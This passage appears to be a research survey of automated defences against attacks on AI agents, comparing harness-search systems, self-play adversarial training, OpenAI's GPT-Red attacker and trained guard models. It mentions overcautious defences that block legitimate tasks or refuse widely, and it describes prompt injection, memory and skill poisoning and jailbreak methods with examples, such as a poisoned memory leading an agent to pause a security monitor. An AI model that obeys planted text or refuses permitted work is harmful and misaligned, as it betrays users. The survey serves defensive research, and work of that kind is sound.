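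Both functions consist of ordinary code and the prompts and rule files it loads, so designing a defence means writing a program. Unlike a passage of text, a program can keep a running total of payments, call a second model that never sees the email, or perform the same check every time, whatever the agent's model has read. But a designer can't improve a program by following a gradient, so they have to write a variant, run it, look at the results and write another.

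### Searches for better agents

Researchers first used such searches to make agents more capable. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a language model write agents as code, test them and store them in an archive, which it read before writing each new agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program, also keeps an archive, so it can base a new version on any earlier one.

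*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the search to the harness and left the model unchanged. According to *HERO* (2026), which adapted the method to program generation, a coding agent reads the source code, execution traces and scores of earlier candidates and writes new ones. It can change prompts, memory, the order of model calls and the agent's checks on its own work. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, the resulting harness had higher average accuracy than four other methods and used fewer context tokens.

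These searches did not involve an attacker. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether that matters by adapting Meta-Harness to look for safe harnesses and comparing it with their own purpose-built system of the same name as the paper. They used Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 risky tasks in simulated environments, and calculated the score as the share of user tasks completed under attack minus the attack success rate. On unseen tasks, Meta-Harness scored 47.3 and EvoSafeHarness scored 61.9. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the way a general search treats any higher score as progress, even if a candidate earned it by refusing widely or by recognising the wording of particular attacks. They compared the systems with only one agent model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

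### How HARD handles a failure

HARD can edit two parts of the harness. The first is a security policy, a list of written principles that φ adds to the model's context. The second is a gate, a list of patterns that ψ compares with each proposed tool call. The gate blocks any call that matches a pattern.

Ruan and colleagues report a failure in which a user asked an agent to prepare a computer for a stress test according to the usual procedure. A poisoned memory described a procedure that began with pausing the machine's security monitor. The agent found the memory, said it would follow the procedure, and tried to shut the monitor down. The judge gave the run 0 for a safe outcome, 0 for awareness of the attack and 0.75 for progress on the user's task.

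A language model called the router assigns each such failure to one of the two parts. It chooses the gate if the run contains a dangerous tool call that a pattern could recognise with few false alarms. A command to stop a security monitor might qualify. It chooses the policy if the failure concerns intent or authority. The florist's original request would go to the policy, because writing a poem involves no dangerous call. If the router chooses the gate with a confidence below 0.55, HARD sends the failure to the policy instead.

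Two designers then work through the failures in batches of eight. The policy designer reads the task and the agent's reasoning, then rewrites the whole list of principles. Its instructions are to merge rules where it can and to state them generally. The gate designer receives only the user's request and the tool calls. It must first identify the harmful call and the part of the command that made it harmful, then add patterns to the existing ones. Each new version takes effect immediately.

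HARD is formally described as a search for the smallest change to the harness that resolves the failures, but the implementation pursues this goal through an instruction in the designers' prompts. HARD does not test whether a new version stops the attack or still allows legitimate tasks before adopting it. The formal description also counts a run as a failure if the agent was not useful enough, but the implementation collects only runs in which the attack succeeded. The designers therefore never receive runs in which an overly strict rule blocked both the attack and the user's task.

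### HARD's results

Ruan and colleagues used HARD to develop a separate defence for each type of attack, so its results below come from more than one harness. They used half of the tasks for development and the other half for testing. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GLM-5.2 served as router and designer. The three hand-made defences were SecureClaw, which filters the context, ClawKeeper, which restricts actions, and OpenClaw Shield, which does both. The figures are attack success rates from the paper's main table.

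| Attack | No defence | Best hand-made defence | HARD, policy only | HARD, gate only | HARD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 36.1% | 16.9% | 53.0% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 63.9% | 36.5% | 32.7% | 30.8% | 13.9% |
| Skill poisoning | 60.5% | 39.5% | 12.3% | 45.7% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive, rewritten request | 36.1% | 30.1% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
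| Adaptive, gradual | 30.9% | 24.1% | 4.8% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's text gives different figures from its table for the combined defence against the four static attacks: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%. The main text describes each static result as the mean of four runs, while the appendix describes a single pass. Most likely, the text reports the mean and the table mostly reports one run. All four figures in the text are possible averages over four runs of the test sets, whereas the table's 1.3% and 7.4% correspond to 1 task in 78 and 6 in 81. With either set of figures, HARD does much better than the hand-made defences on all four attacks.

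The gain was much smaller against an attacker that keeps its goal but rewrites the request after seeing how the agent responded. Successful attacks fell from 30 of 83 tasks (36.1%) to 22 (26.5%). ClawKeeper, the best hand-made defence here, let through 25, and a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

The policy alone did better than the policy and gate together against the gradual attack, which spreads a harmful goal over several requests that each look reasonable. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the gate handles the failures that a pattern can catch, leaving the policy designer fewer failures from which to learn general principles. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command piece by piece over five turns. None of the combined defence's 18 patterns matched it, and its policy did not block it either. The policy developed without the gate included a principle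 about disguised commands, and the agent using that policy refused.

When the gate developed alone against the gradual attack, it grew to 97 patterns in five rounds. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks that supplied the failures, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the held-out tasks. Most of the 97 patterns evidently described attacks that HARD had already encountered.

The effect on usefulness depended on the attack. Under memory poisoning, the combined defence raised the share of user tasks completed from 57.8% to 85.9%, and under skill poisoning from 49.3% to 95.1%. Under indirect injection, it lowered the share from 24.2% to 17.8%, and the policy alone lowered it to 6.7%. Ruan and colleagues attribute these low figures mainly to the difficulty of the setting, since the undefended agent also did badly, but this doesn't explain why the agent completed fewer tasks with the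 defences than without them.

The choice of designer made an even larger difference. Ruan and colleagues repeated the search for defences against memory poisoning with four models as designers. Clean utility was between 94.7% and 96.4% for all four designers, but how well the defences worked under attack varied widely.

| Designer | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
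| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.1% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| No defence | 57.8% | 63.9% |

GPT-5.5's defence was the least secure of the four and by far the least useful under attack. Since HARD learns only from successful attacks, nothing in its loop would have prompted GPT-5.5 to relax the rules.

### SHE: four parts and an acceptance test

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, but one that tests each version before adopting it. It divides the harness into four parts. The system prompt sets out general conduct. A rule bank holds rules, each with a condition and a response such as a warning or a block. The tool policy governs what the agent may do with its tools and checks tool results and final answers. A safety memory stores lessons from failures that earlier edits did not fix. Like Membrane's memory, it pairs forbidden behaviour with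 similar permitted behaviour.

For each failure, a language model records the kind of harm, the route by which the risk entered and the way the agent went wrong. It then selects the responsible part, or a few parts, and proposes an edit in that part's fixed format. A first check rejects edits that appear to improve safety by removing a capability or by exploiting the evaluator. SHE then runs the edited harness and adopts it only if

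S(new) > S(best) and U(new) ≥ U(best)

where S is the safety score and U is the usefulness score. This rule is stricter than a utility floor, because it allows no loss of usefulness from one accepted version to the next. In a search of 20 rounds, SHE accepted an edit in round 5, rejected every candidate in the next eleven rounds, and accepted its last one in round 17.

The search used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, each run both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. Qu and colleagues tested the result on 185 other tasks, with an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2.

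| Defence | Attack success | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| SafeHarness (hand-made) | 17.1% | 42.8% | 31.6% |
| SHE before the search | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| SHE after the search | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |

Qu and colleagues started SHE with a generic prompt, a small set of rules, one memory entry and a generic tool policy. Before any search, this starting version accounted for 26.0 points of the 29.1-point fall in attack success. The search contributed more to usefulness, raising the share of user tasks completed under attack by 14.1 points, to above the undefended agent's level. Indirect injection was again an exception, as the agent completed 35.7% of user tasks after the search and 46.5% without any defence.

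GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures, wrote the edits and judged the runs, both during the search and in the final test. The search might therefore have selected edits that suited this particular judge. A test on AgentHarm, which SHE had not used during the search, makes it less likely that this explains the whole improvement. GPT-4o judged that test, and the harm score still fell from 19.8% before the search to 9.8% after it, compared with 51.9% for the undefended agent.

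Qu and colleagues also replaced each part of the finished harness with its starting version, one part at a time. Removing the safety memory's learned content did the most damage, raising attack success from 5.5% to 7.7% and lowering the share of user tasks completed under attack from 47.6% to 40.7%.

### Evolution Under Fire: a tree of programs

HARD and SHE each improve one current harness, whereas *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every tested version so that the search can return to an older one when a line of changes brings no improvement. Each version is a complete folder of code and prompts, which may include planners, critics and records of earlier steps. It must accept the conversation so far and return the agent's next message, but its design is otherwise unrestricted. Each version runs in isolation and may make at most 16 calls to the agent's model per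 task, however many internal checks it includes.

The system starts each new version by selecting a parent. A GPT-5 agent called the diagnoser then spends up to 28 rounds examining the parent's code, scores and transcripts, along with results from elsewhere in the tree, and describes what went wrong. A separate GPT-5 agent, the expander, creates the child by writing and deleting files. The system first runs the child through tests that need little compute, and if it passes, runs the complete benchmark.

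A child can become a parent only if it retains at least 80% of the original harness's successes on every measure of usefulness. The original harness completed 27 of 60 ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, so a child must complete at least 22. Children that fail stay in the archive, where the diagnoser can learn from their mistakes.

Among the eligible versions, the system chooses parents from the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Three hypothetical candidates illustrate this.

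| Candidate | Successful attacks (of 100) | Completed tasks (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 70 |

B beats C because it stops more attacks and completes more tasks. A is safer than B but less useful, so neither beats the other and both are on the front. A search that kept only the safest candidate would discard B, although a small change might make B as safe as A without losing the 15 extra tasks it completes.

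Test results are estimates, and C might be better than B on other tasks. The system therefore replaces each measured rate with a random value near it before working out the front. If a candidate succeeded in s of n cases, the system draws the value from Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), which becomes narrower as n grows. For 28 successes in 60 cases, the draws have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, while for 17 in 560 it is less than one. With these random values, C sometimes lands on the front and has a chance to become a parent.

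After a first round of harness search, the system looks for new attacks. GPT-5 rewrites only the planted text in cases where a good harness completed the user's task and resisted the attack. A new attack counts only if it succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task, which excludes attacks that merely derail the agent. On AgentDyn, 82 attacks qualified. The harness search then resumed with these attacks as additional tests, and the diagnoser used candidates' failures on them as evidence. AEGIS switches between attack and defence for eight rounds, whereas Evolution Under Fire did so only once.

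Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on the AgentDyn benchmark, where agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from outside content. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The last column below shows how often the agent carried out the attackers' goals when a user openly and legitimately asked for them.

| Harness | Successful attacks (of 560) | User tasks completed under attack (of 560) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Legitimate direct requests completed (of 28) |
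|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 282 | 202 | 27 | 28 |
| Evolved | 17 | 219 | 28 | 25 |
| ROPE | 24 | 166 | 18 | 24 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 89 | 9 | 19 |
| AgentWatcher | 0 | 53 | 23 | 28 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

ROPE is a hand-made defence that allows sensitive values in an action only if they come from a trusted source, and AgentWatcher is a hand-made monitor. Several hand-made defences stopped more attacks than the evolved harness, but none completed nearly as many user tasks under attack. The evolved harness did much worse on Agent-SafetyBench with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, where unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0% and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

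### Which parts of the search helped

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents, each with 128 attempts starting from the original harness. Choosing from the Pareto front led to a harness with an attack success rate of 9.3%, compared with 19.1% for choosing at random among all eligible versions and 28.0% for always continuing a single line. The single line then got worse, ending at 44.1%. It also produced the most eligible versions, 63 compared with 33 for the Pareto search, so staying above the utility floor was evidently much easier than improving security.

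To measure the effect of the generated attacks, the researchers continued the harness search twice from the same saved state, once with those attacks and once without. Among candidates at least as useful as the final harness on all three measures, the best from the search with generated attacks allowed 17 of 560 attacks, and the best from the search without them allowed 146.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the generated attacks. Candidates from both searches had to match the usefulness of the final harness, which itself came from the search that used those attacks. If candidates only have to meet the 80% usefulness floor, the search without generated attacks also found one candidate that allowed at most 32 attacks, while the search with them found four such candidates. Using attacks that followed fixed rules instead led to the same 3.0% attack success rate, but lower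 usefulness on all three measures. A simpler source of additional attacks may therefore provide much of the security gain.

A more basic problem is that the AgentDyn results come from the cases used in the search. Appendix D lists a single set of cases and describes no separate test set. Every candidate that survived the early checks ran on every case, the search used those results to choose parents, and the diagnoser could read the transcripts. The 17 successful attacks therefore measure how well the search solved its training problems. Wang and colleagues did check selected harnesses for benchmark names and copied attack wording, which guards against the crudest form of memorisation.

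The evolved harness also worked on a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further search. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 5 of 560, and the number of user tasks completed under attack rose from 341 to 355. This is good evidence that the harness does not depend on the quirks of GPT-4o-mini, but the cases were the same as before. On the 82 generated attacks, successes fell from 58 to 15, so 18% still succeeded even though the search had used those attacks as feedback.

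### What the evolved defences contain

The four systems give their designers very different amounts of freedom.

| System | What the designer may edit | Condition for keeping a version | Separate test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | A list of principles and a list of blocking patterns | No acceptance test | Yes |
| SHE | Entries in four parts, each with a fixed format | Safer and no less useful | Yes |
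| EvoSafeHarness | Any policy text, and code for the prompt, tool calls and tool results | Code review and staged tests | Yes |
| Evolution Under Fire | Every file in the harness | At least 80% of the original usefulness to become a parent | No |

HARD's defences take familiar forms. A gate rule, for example, names some tools, gives a text pattern for their arguments and adds a short message for the user. In one case, a user asked the agent to list programs that run with administrator rights, supposedly for a security audit. After a single failure, HARD wrote a pattern that blocked the search, though it would also block the same search in a genuine audit. The policy HARD wrote from the same failure made an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the user's claim as authorisation.

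In another case, the user asked for a software package that secretly steals cloud credentials. The policy worked, but the pattern failed because it required two telltale terms to appear on the same line of code.

One rule that SHE learned covers requests to download the best note-taking app on a phone. The starting harness let the agent open the app store and try to install something before a general rule stopped it. The new rule allows recommendations and links to official stores but blocks installation, and a second rule corrects any false claim that the agent has installed the app. The user might reasonably want the app installed, but SHE took the idea that installation is unsafe from the benchmark's definition of the task, and its search could only enforce that judgement, not test it.

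Wang and colleagues do not print their winning harness, so readers cannot see what the most open-ended of these searches produced. Li and colleagues describe their harnesses in more detail. They ran EvoSafeHarness separately for five agent models in each of three settings: file management, finance and telecom customer service. Averaged over the 15 resulting harnesses, direct attack success fell from 50.9% to 12.6% and indirect attack success from 40.4% to 7.4%, while clean utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already hard to attack and gained little, while 74.3% of direct attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash still succeeded in the file-management setting.

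All 15 harnesses compare the agent's proposed actions with what the user asked for. In one finance task, an attacker planted text that turned an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness did not detect the planted text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked for a purchase. Only two of the 15 also search incoming text for hidden instructions, and both protect Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues point out that the detector inside a harness is a copy of the agent's own model, so an injection that fools the agent is likely to get past the detector too.

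Some harnesses also keep a record of earlier actions. One finance harness lets the agent sell an asset or pay an outside account, but once the agent has done one, it blocks the other, because the two together could empty the user's account.

The search removed defences as well as adding them. Early candidates often blocked individual routes for leaking a file, such as uploading it or copying it to a hidden folder. Later ones replaced these blocks with the rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the locations named in the task. In one telecom harness, a general safety policy stopped no attacks that the specific checks missed and lowered utility by 10 points, so the search deleted it. HARD's gate designer cannot delete defences in this way, because HARD automatically keeps all existing patterns.

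EvoSafeHarness produces these general rules partly because a separate model reviews each candidate before testing. The reviewer reads the policy and the code but not the search tasks, and sends back any rule that could be evaded by renaming a file or rewording a request. Li and colleagues repeated three searches without the reviewer. The winning candidates scored as well as or better than those from the reviewed searches on the search tasks, but 9 to 31 points worse on the held-out tasks. One protected personal data only when the agent used either of two tools named in the rule.

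These defences are mostly recombinations of known ideas. Checking actions against the user's request and tracking where data goes both appear in earlier hand-made systems, and EvoSafeHarness begins its search with principles drawn from DRIFT and CaMeL. Without these principles, the score on held-out tasks was 9.5 to 11.9 points lower in three comparisons, each based on one search per condition. Even a defence found without them would be weak evidence of invention, because the designer model's training data probably included descriptions of published defences. The defences are more original in how they fit a particular setting, as in the rule about selling an asset and paying an outside account, although that rule would probably be familiar to a bank's fraud department.

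## Training models on machine-made attacks

Searching for a better harness leaves the agent's model unchanged. A developer who controls the model's weights can also use adversarial training, which trains the model on machine-made attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the simplest form, the developer collects attacks that work on the current model and trains the next version on them. But those attacks exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different ones. Self-play addresses this by training an attacker and a defender at the same time, so that each keeps adjusting to the other.

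### The two rewards

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington built such a game for jailbreaks in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, to disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look suspicious. It then answers each rewritten request as the defender, without access to the attacker's private reasoning. A guard model checks whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

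These verdicts determine the rewards. The model learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely in future. In simplified notation, with both terms counting equally:

defender's reward = H + R

attacker's reward = −(H + R)

H is +1 if the answer is harmless and −1 if it is harmful. R is +1 if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and −1 if it does the opposite. The attacker and defender both earn points for following a set format, and the attacker also earns points for preserving the intent of the original request.

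R keeps the defender useful. A defender that refuses everything scores 2 on each harmful request and 0 on each harmless one, an average of 1. A defender that refuses only the harmful requests averages 2. If every request were harmful, both would score 2, and training would not favour the useful one. Safety training can make a model refuse too much. When Liu and colleagues applied a different training method, LLM-LAT, to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, it removed nearly all harmful answers. But the share of harmless prompts that the model answered on XSTest, a collection of prompts that resemble dangerous ones, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the model answered about 95% of them.

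Agents need a different reward, because an agent that stops when it sees an injection abandons a user who did nothing wrong. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use this pair:

attacker's reward = a

defender's reward = u × (1 − a)

Here a is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. An assistant is rewarded only if it writes the summary without the florist's tulip poem. It gets no reward if it adds the poem, or if it refuses to go on after reading the florist's email, since the user then gets no summary.

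### What self-play adds

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a simplified game. Each exchange gets a single score, which is negative for a harmful answer and zero for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour, no prompt can produce a harmful answer. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to it and make the score negative, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

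The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because "harmful" means whatever the scoring model classifies as harmful, and a defender that refuses everything would also satisfy it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that actual training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

The trained models still failed often. Liu and colleagues tested them on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the plain requests for training.

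| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | Disguised harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

To test whether it helps to train against an attacker that keeps changing, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B as a defender against a fixed set of attacks. That version let through 50.5% of the disguised harmful requests, compared with 37.2% for the version trained by self-play. But the two versions did about equally well on jailbreaks written by internet users (10.4% and 10.6%), and the version trained on fixed attacks answered slightly more of the disguised harmless requests.

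Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though it started from many different requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. An attacker can keep repeating whatever works against a fixed defender, but in self-play the defender soon learns to resist it.

The resistance carried over only partly to adaptive attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. A likely reason is that each training game consists of one request and one answer, so the defender is never trained against attacks that build up over a conversation, as X-Teaming does.

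The guard model that supplied the rewards also scored some of the tests, but Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that the defender did not just learn to get good scores from that particular guard. Other judges scored the PAIR and X-Teaming tests, and when a different guard model supplied the rewards, the original guard's scores still showed a large improvement.

### From the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

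OpenAI has used machine-made attacks to train models that it sells. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) described an update to the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent. The attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to users, so its own attacker had more information than an outsider would.

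Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In a demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against this attacker, focusing on the attacks that still worked, and gave all Atlas users a retrained model. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI shares the NCSC's doubt that prompt injection can ever be fully solved and expects to continue this work for years.

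Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a much larger effort. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model specifically to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). GPT-Red trained by self-play with a varied group of defender models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Each practice scenario specified what text GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as success.

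After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that others cannot use its capabilities.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of an existing test arena for indirect injection, using scenarios that had not appeared in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made, and a machine can usually make far more, so the figures do not show which side wrote better individual attacks. A large number of attacks is still useful to a defender who wants training data.

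GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive new item and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order. So attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system, which makes it more plausible that training on simulated attacks is useful.

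### What 0.05% measures

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct-injection attempts. The company also says general capabilities and over-refusal did not get worse.

The 0.05% figure measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, the same attacker that generated its training attacks. OpenAI used held-out scenarios for the test, so GPT-5.6 could not have memorised the answers, but it could have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's injections. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of injection, GPT-5.6 is neither trained nor tested on it.

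*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the published models from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had also trained defenders against evolving attackers. An attacker from outside those projects succeeded against every model more than 92% of the time. A low failure rate against the training opponent is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do against other attackers. GPT-5.6 might not do as badly as these models, since OpenAI used far more computing power and a varied group of practice defenders.

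The figure is also an average over single attempts, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains in its description of the test. A real attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 250 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁵⁰ ≈ 12%

Real attempts are not independent. If the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, most targets would be safer than this and a few would be much less safe.

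Tests with other attacks give higher failure rates. In the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 on known injections that arrive through web search and function calls, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 and 0.697 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports perfect scores on an easier test, with injections in connected apps, for both GPT-5.5 and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it in ChatGPT in August, so this test no longer distinguishes between recent models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time and on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, which would mean several successes over hundreds of attempts.

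GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test, which runs difficult conversations against the model without its outer safeguards. This would be expected if the model mainly improves against the kinds of attack it was trained on, because GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. Still, these comparisons can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, as GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

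All the success and failure rates for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a preprint with more details. OpenAI's evidence on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is even less specific. It describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, and credits new training techniques that it does not explain in its summary. It checked the improvement with its latest automated attackers, jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and internal and external testers. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. If these claims are right, the lack of progress on jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was not due to a limit of training itself.

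### Training a guard instead of the model

Training the protected model can weaken its other abilities and has to be repeated for the next model. A developer can avoid both problems by training a separate guard model on machine-made attacks. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-5.6. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and improved its outer safeguards' coverage of the jailbreaks it found.

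Qi and colleagues describe their own procedure in more detail. Their guard, DARWIN-Guard, judges only prompts. It starts as a copy of an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, and trains against an attacker that keeps a growing pool of disguise strategies. For each training prompt, the attacker makes a limited number of attempts to disguise it so that the current guard gives the wrong label. It keeps the first version that succeeds, or the last one if none does. The guard then trains on the disguised prompt and on the original, with the correct label for both:

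training loss = error on disguised prompt + error on original prompt

The second term prevents the guard from getting worse at plain requests while it learns to deal with disguised ones.

DARWIN-Guard's attacker, like Self-RedTeam's, disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because the guard could otherwise learn to treat any elaborate wording as a sign of danger. When Qi and colleagues left harmless prompts undisguised, the guard let through 59.0% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, down from 80.0%, and 81.5% of PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, down from 98.8%. When they removed the harmless prompts, the two figures fell to 25.0% and 58.2%. Membrane's harmless twins serve the same purpose, but Membrane stores what it learns as readable text, while DARWIN-Guard stores it in weights.

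Qi and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's evolution contributes. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts each guard caught across nine collections. All trained versions used the same budget and number of examples.

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks from an attacker fixed at an intermediate stage | 90.3% |
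| Fresh attacks from the final attacker, which no longer changes | 92.5% |
| Evolving attacker that does not adjust its strategies to the guard | 91.7% |
| Evolving attacker that does | 95.0% |

Training on a fixed set of attacks produced nearly half of the improvement. The rest required fresh attacks and an attacker that responded to the guard. The best competing guard, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 89.0%.

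The guard did less well on unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of the training and measured how often they got past the guard. The rate fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end, compared with 49% when the attacker's pool of strategies stayed fixed, so the guard did learn something general.

DARWIN-Guard blocked one in five of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while YuFeng-XGuard blocked two in five. DARWIN-Guard may have had an advantage because its harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection built to study over-refusal.

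Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first published in 2025, start from a "constitution", a set of rules written by people that lists which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the rules to generate examples of both, including some in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, people can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for an attacker to find a weakness. The quality of the data depends on how well the rules describe the danger and how varied the examples are. A version from January 2026 judges each response together with the conversation that led to it. It screens all traffic with classifiers that need little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

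### When the extra attacks are repeats

Automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work, as OpenAI noted in an earlier account of its red-teaming research. The PIPETTE study by He and colleagues tested how this repetition affects the defence.

The researchers used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trained against a fixed copy of a small open model on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDyn benchmark. The researchers kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

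The researchers then trained the model on one collection or the other. They used either reinforcement learning, with the reward u × (1 − a), or supervised training, in which the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested every agent on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training, two of which were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack against each agent. The last column shows the results with He and colleagues' own generator, PIPETTE-Red.

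| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE-Red's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection of injections led to a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but the differences were eight, one and two pairs out of 40 test pairs. Only the first is large, and even that falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

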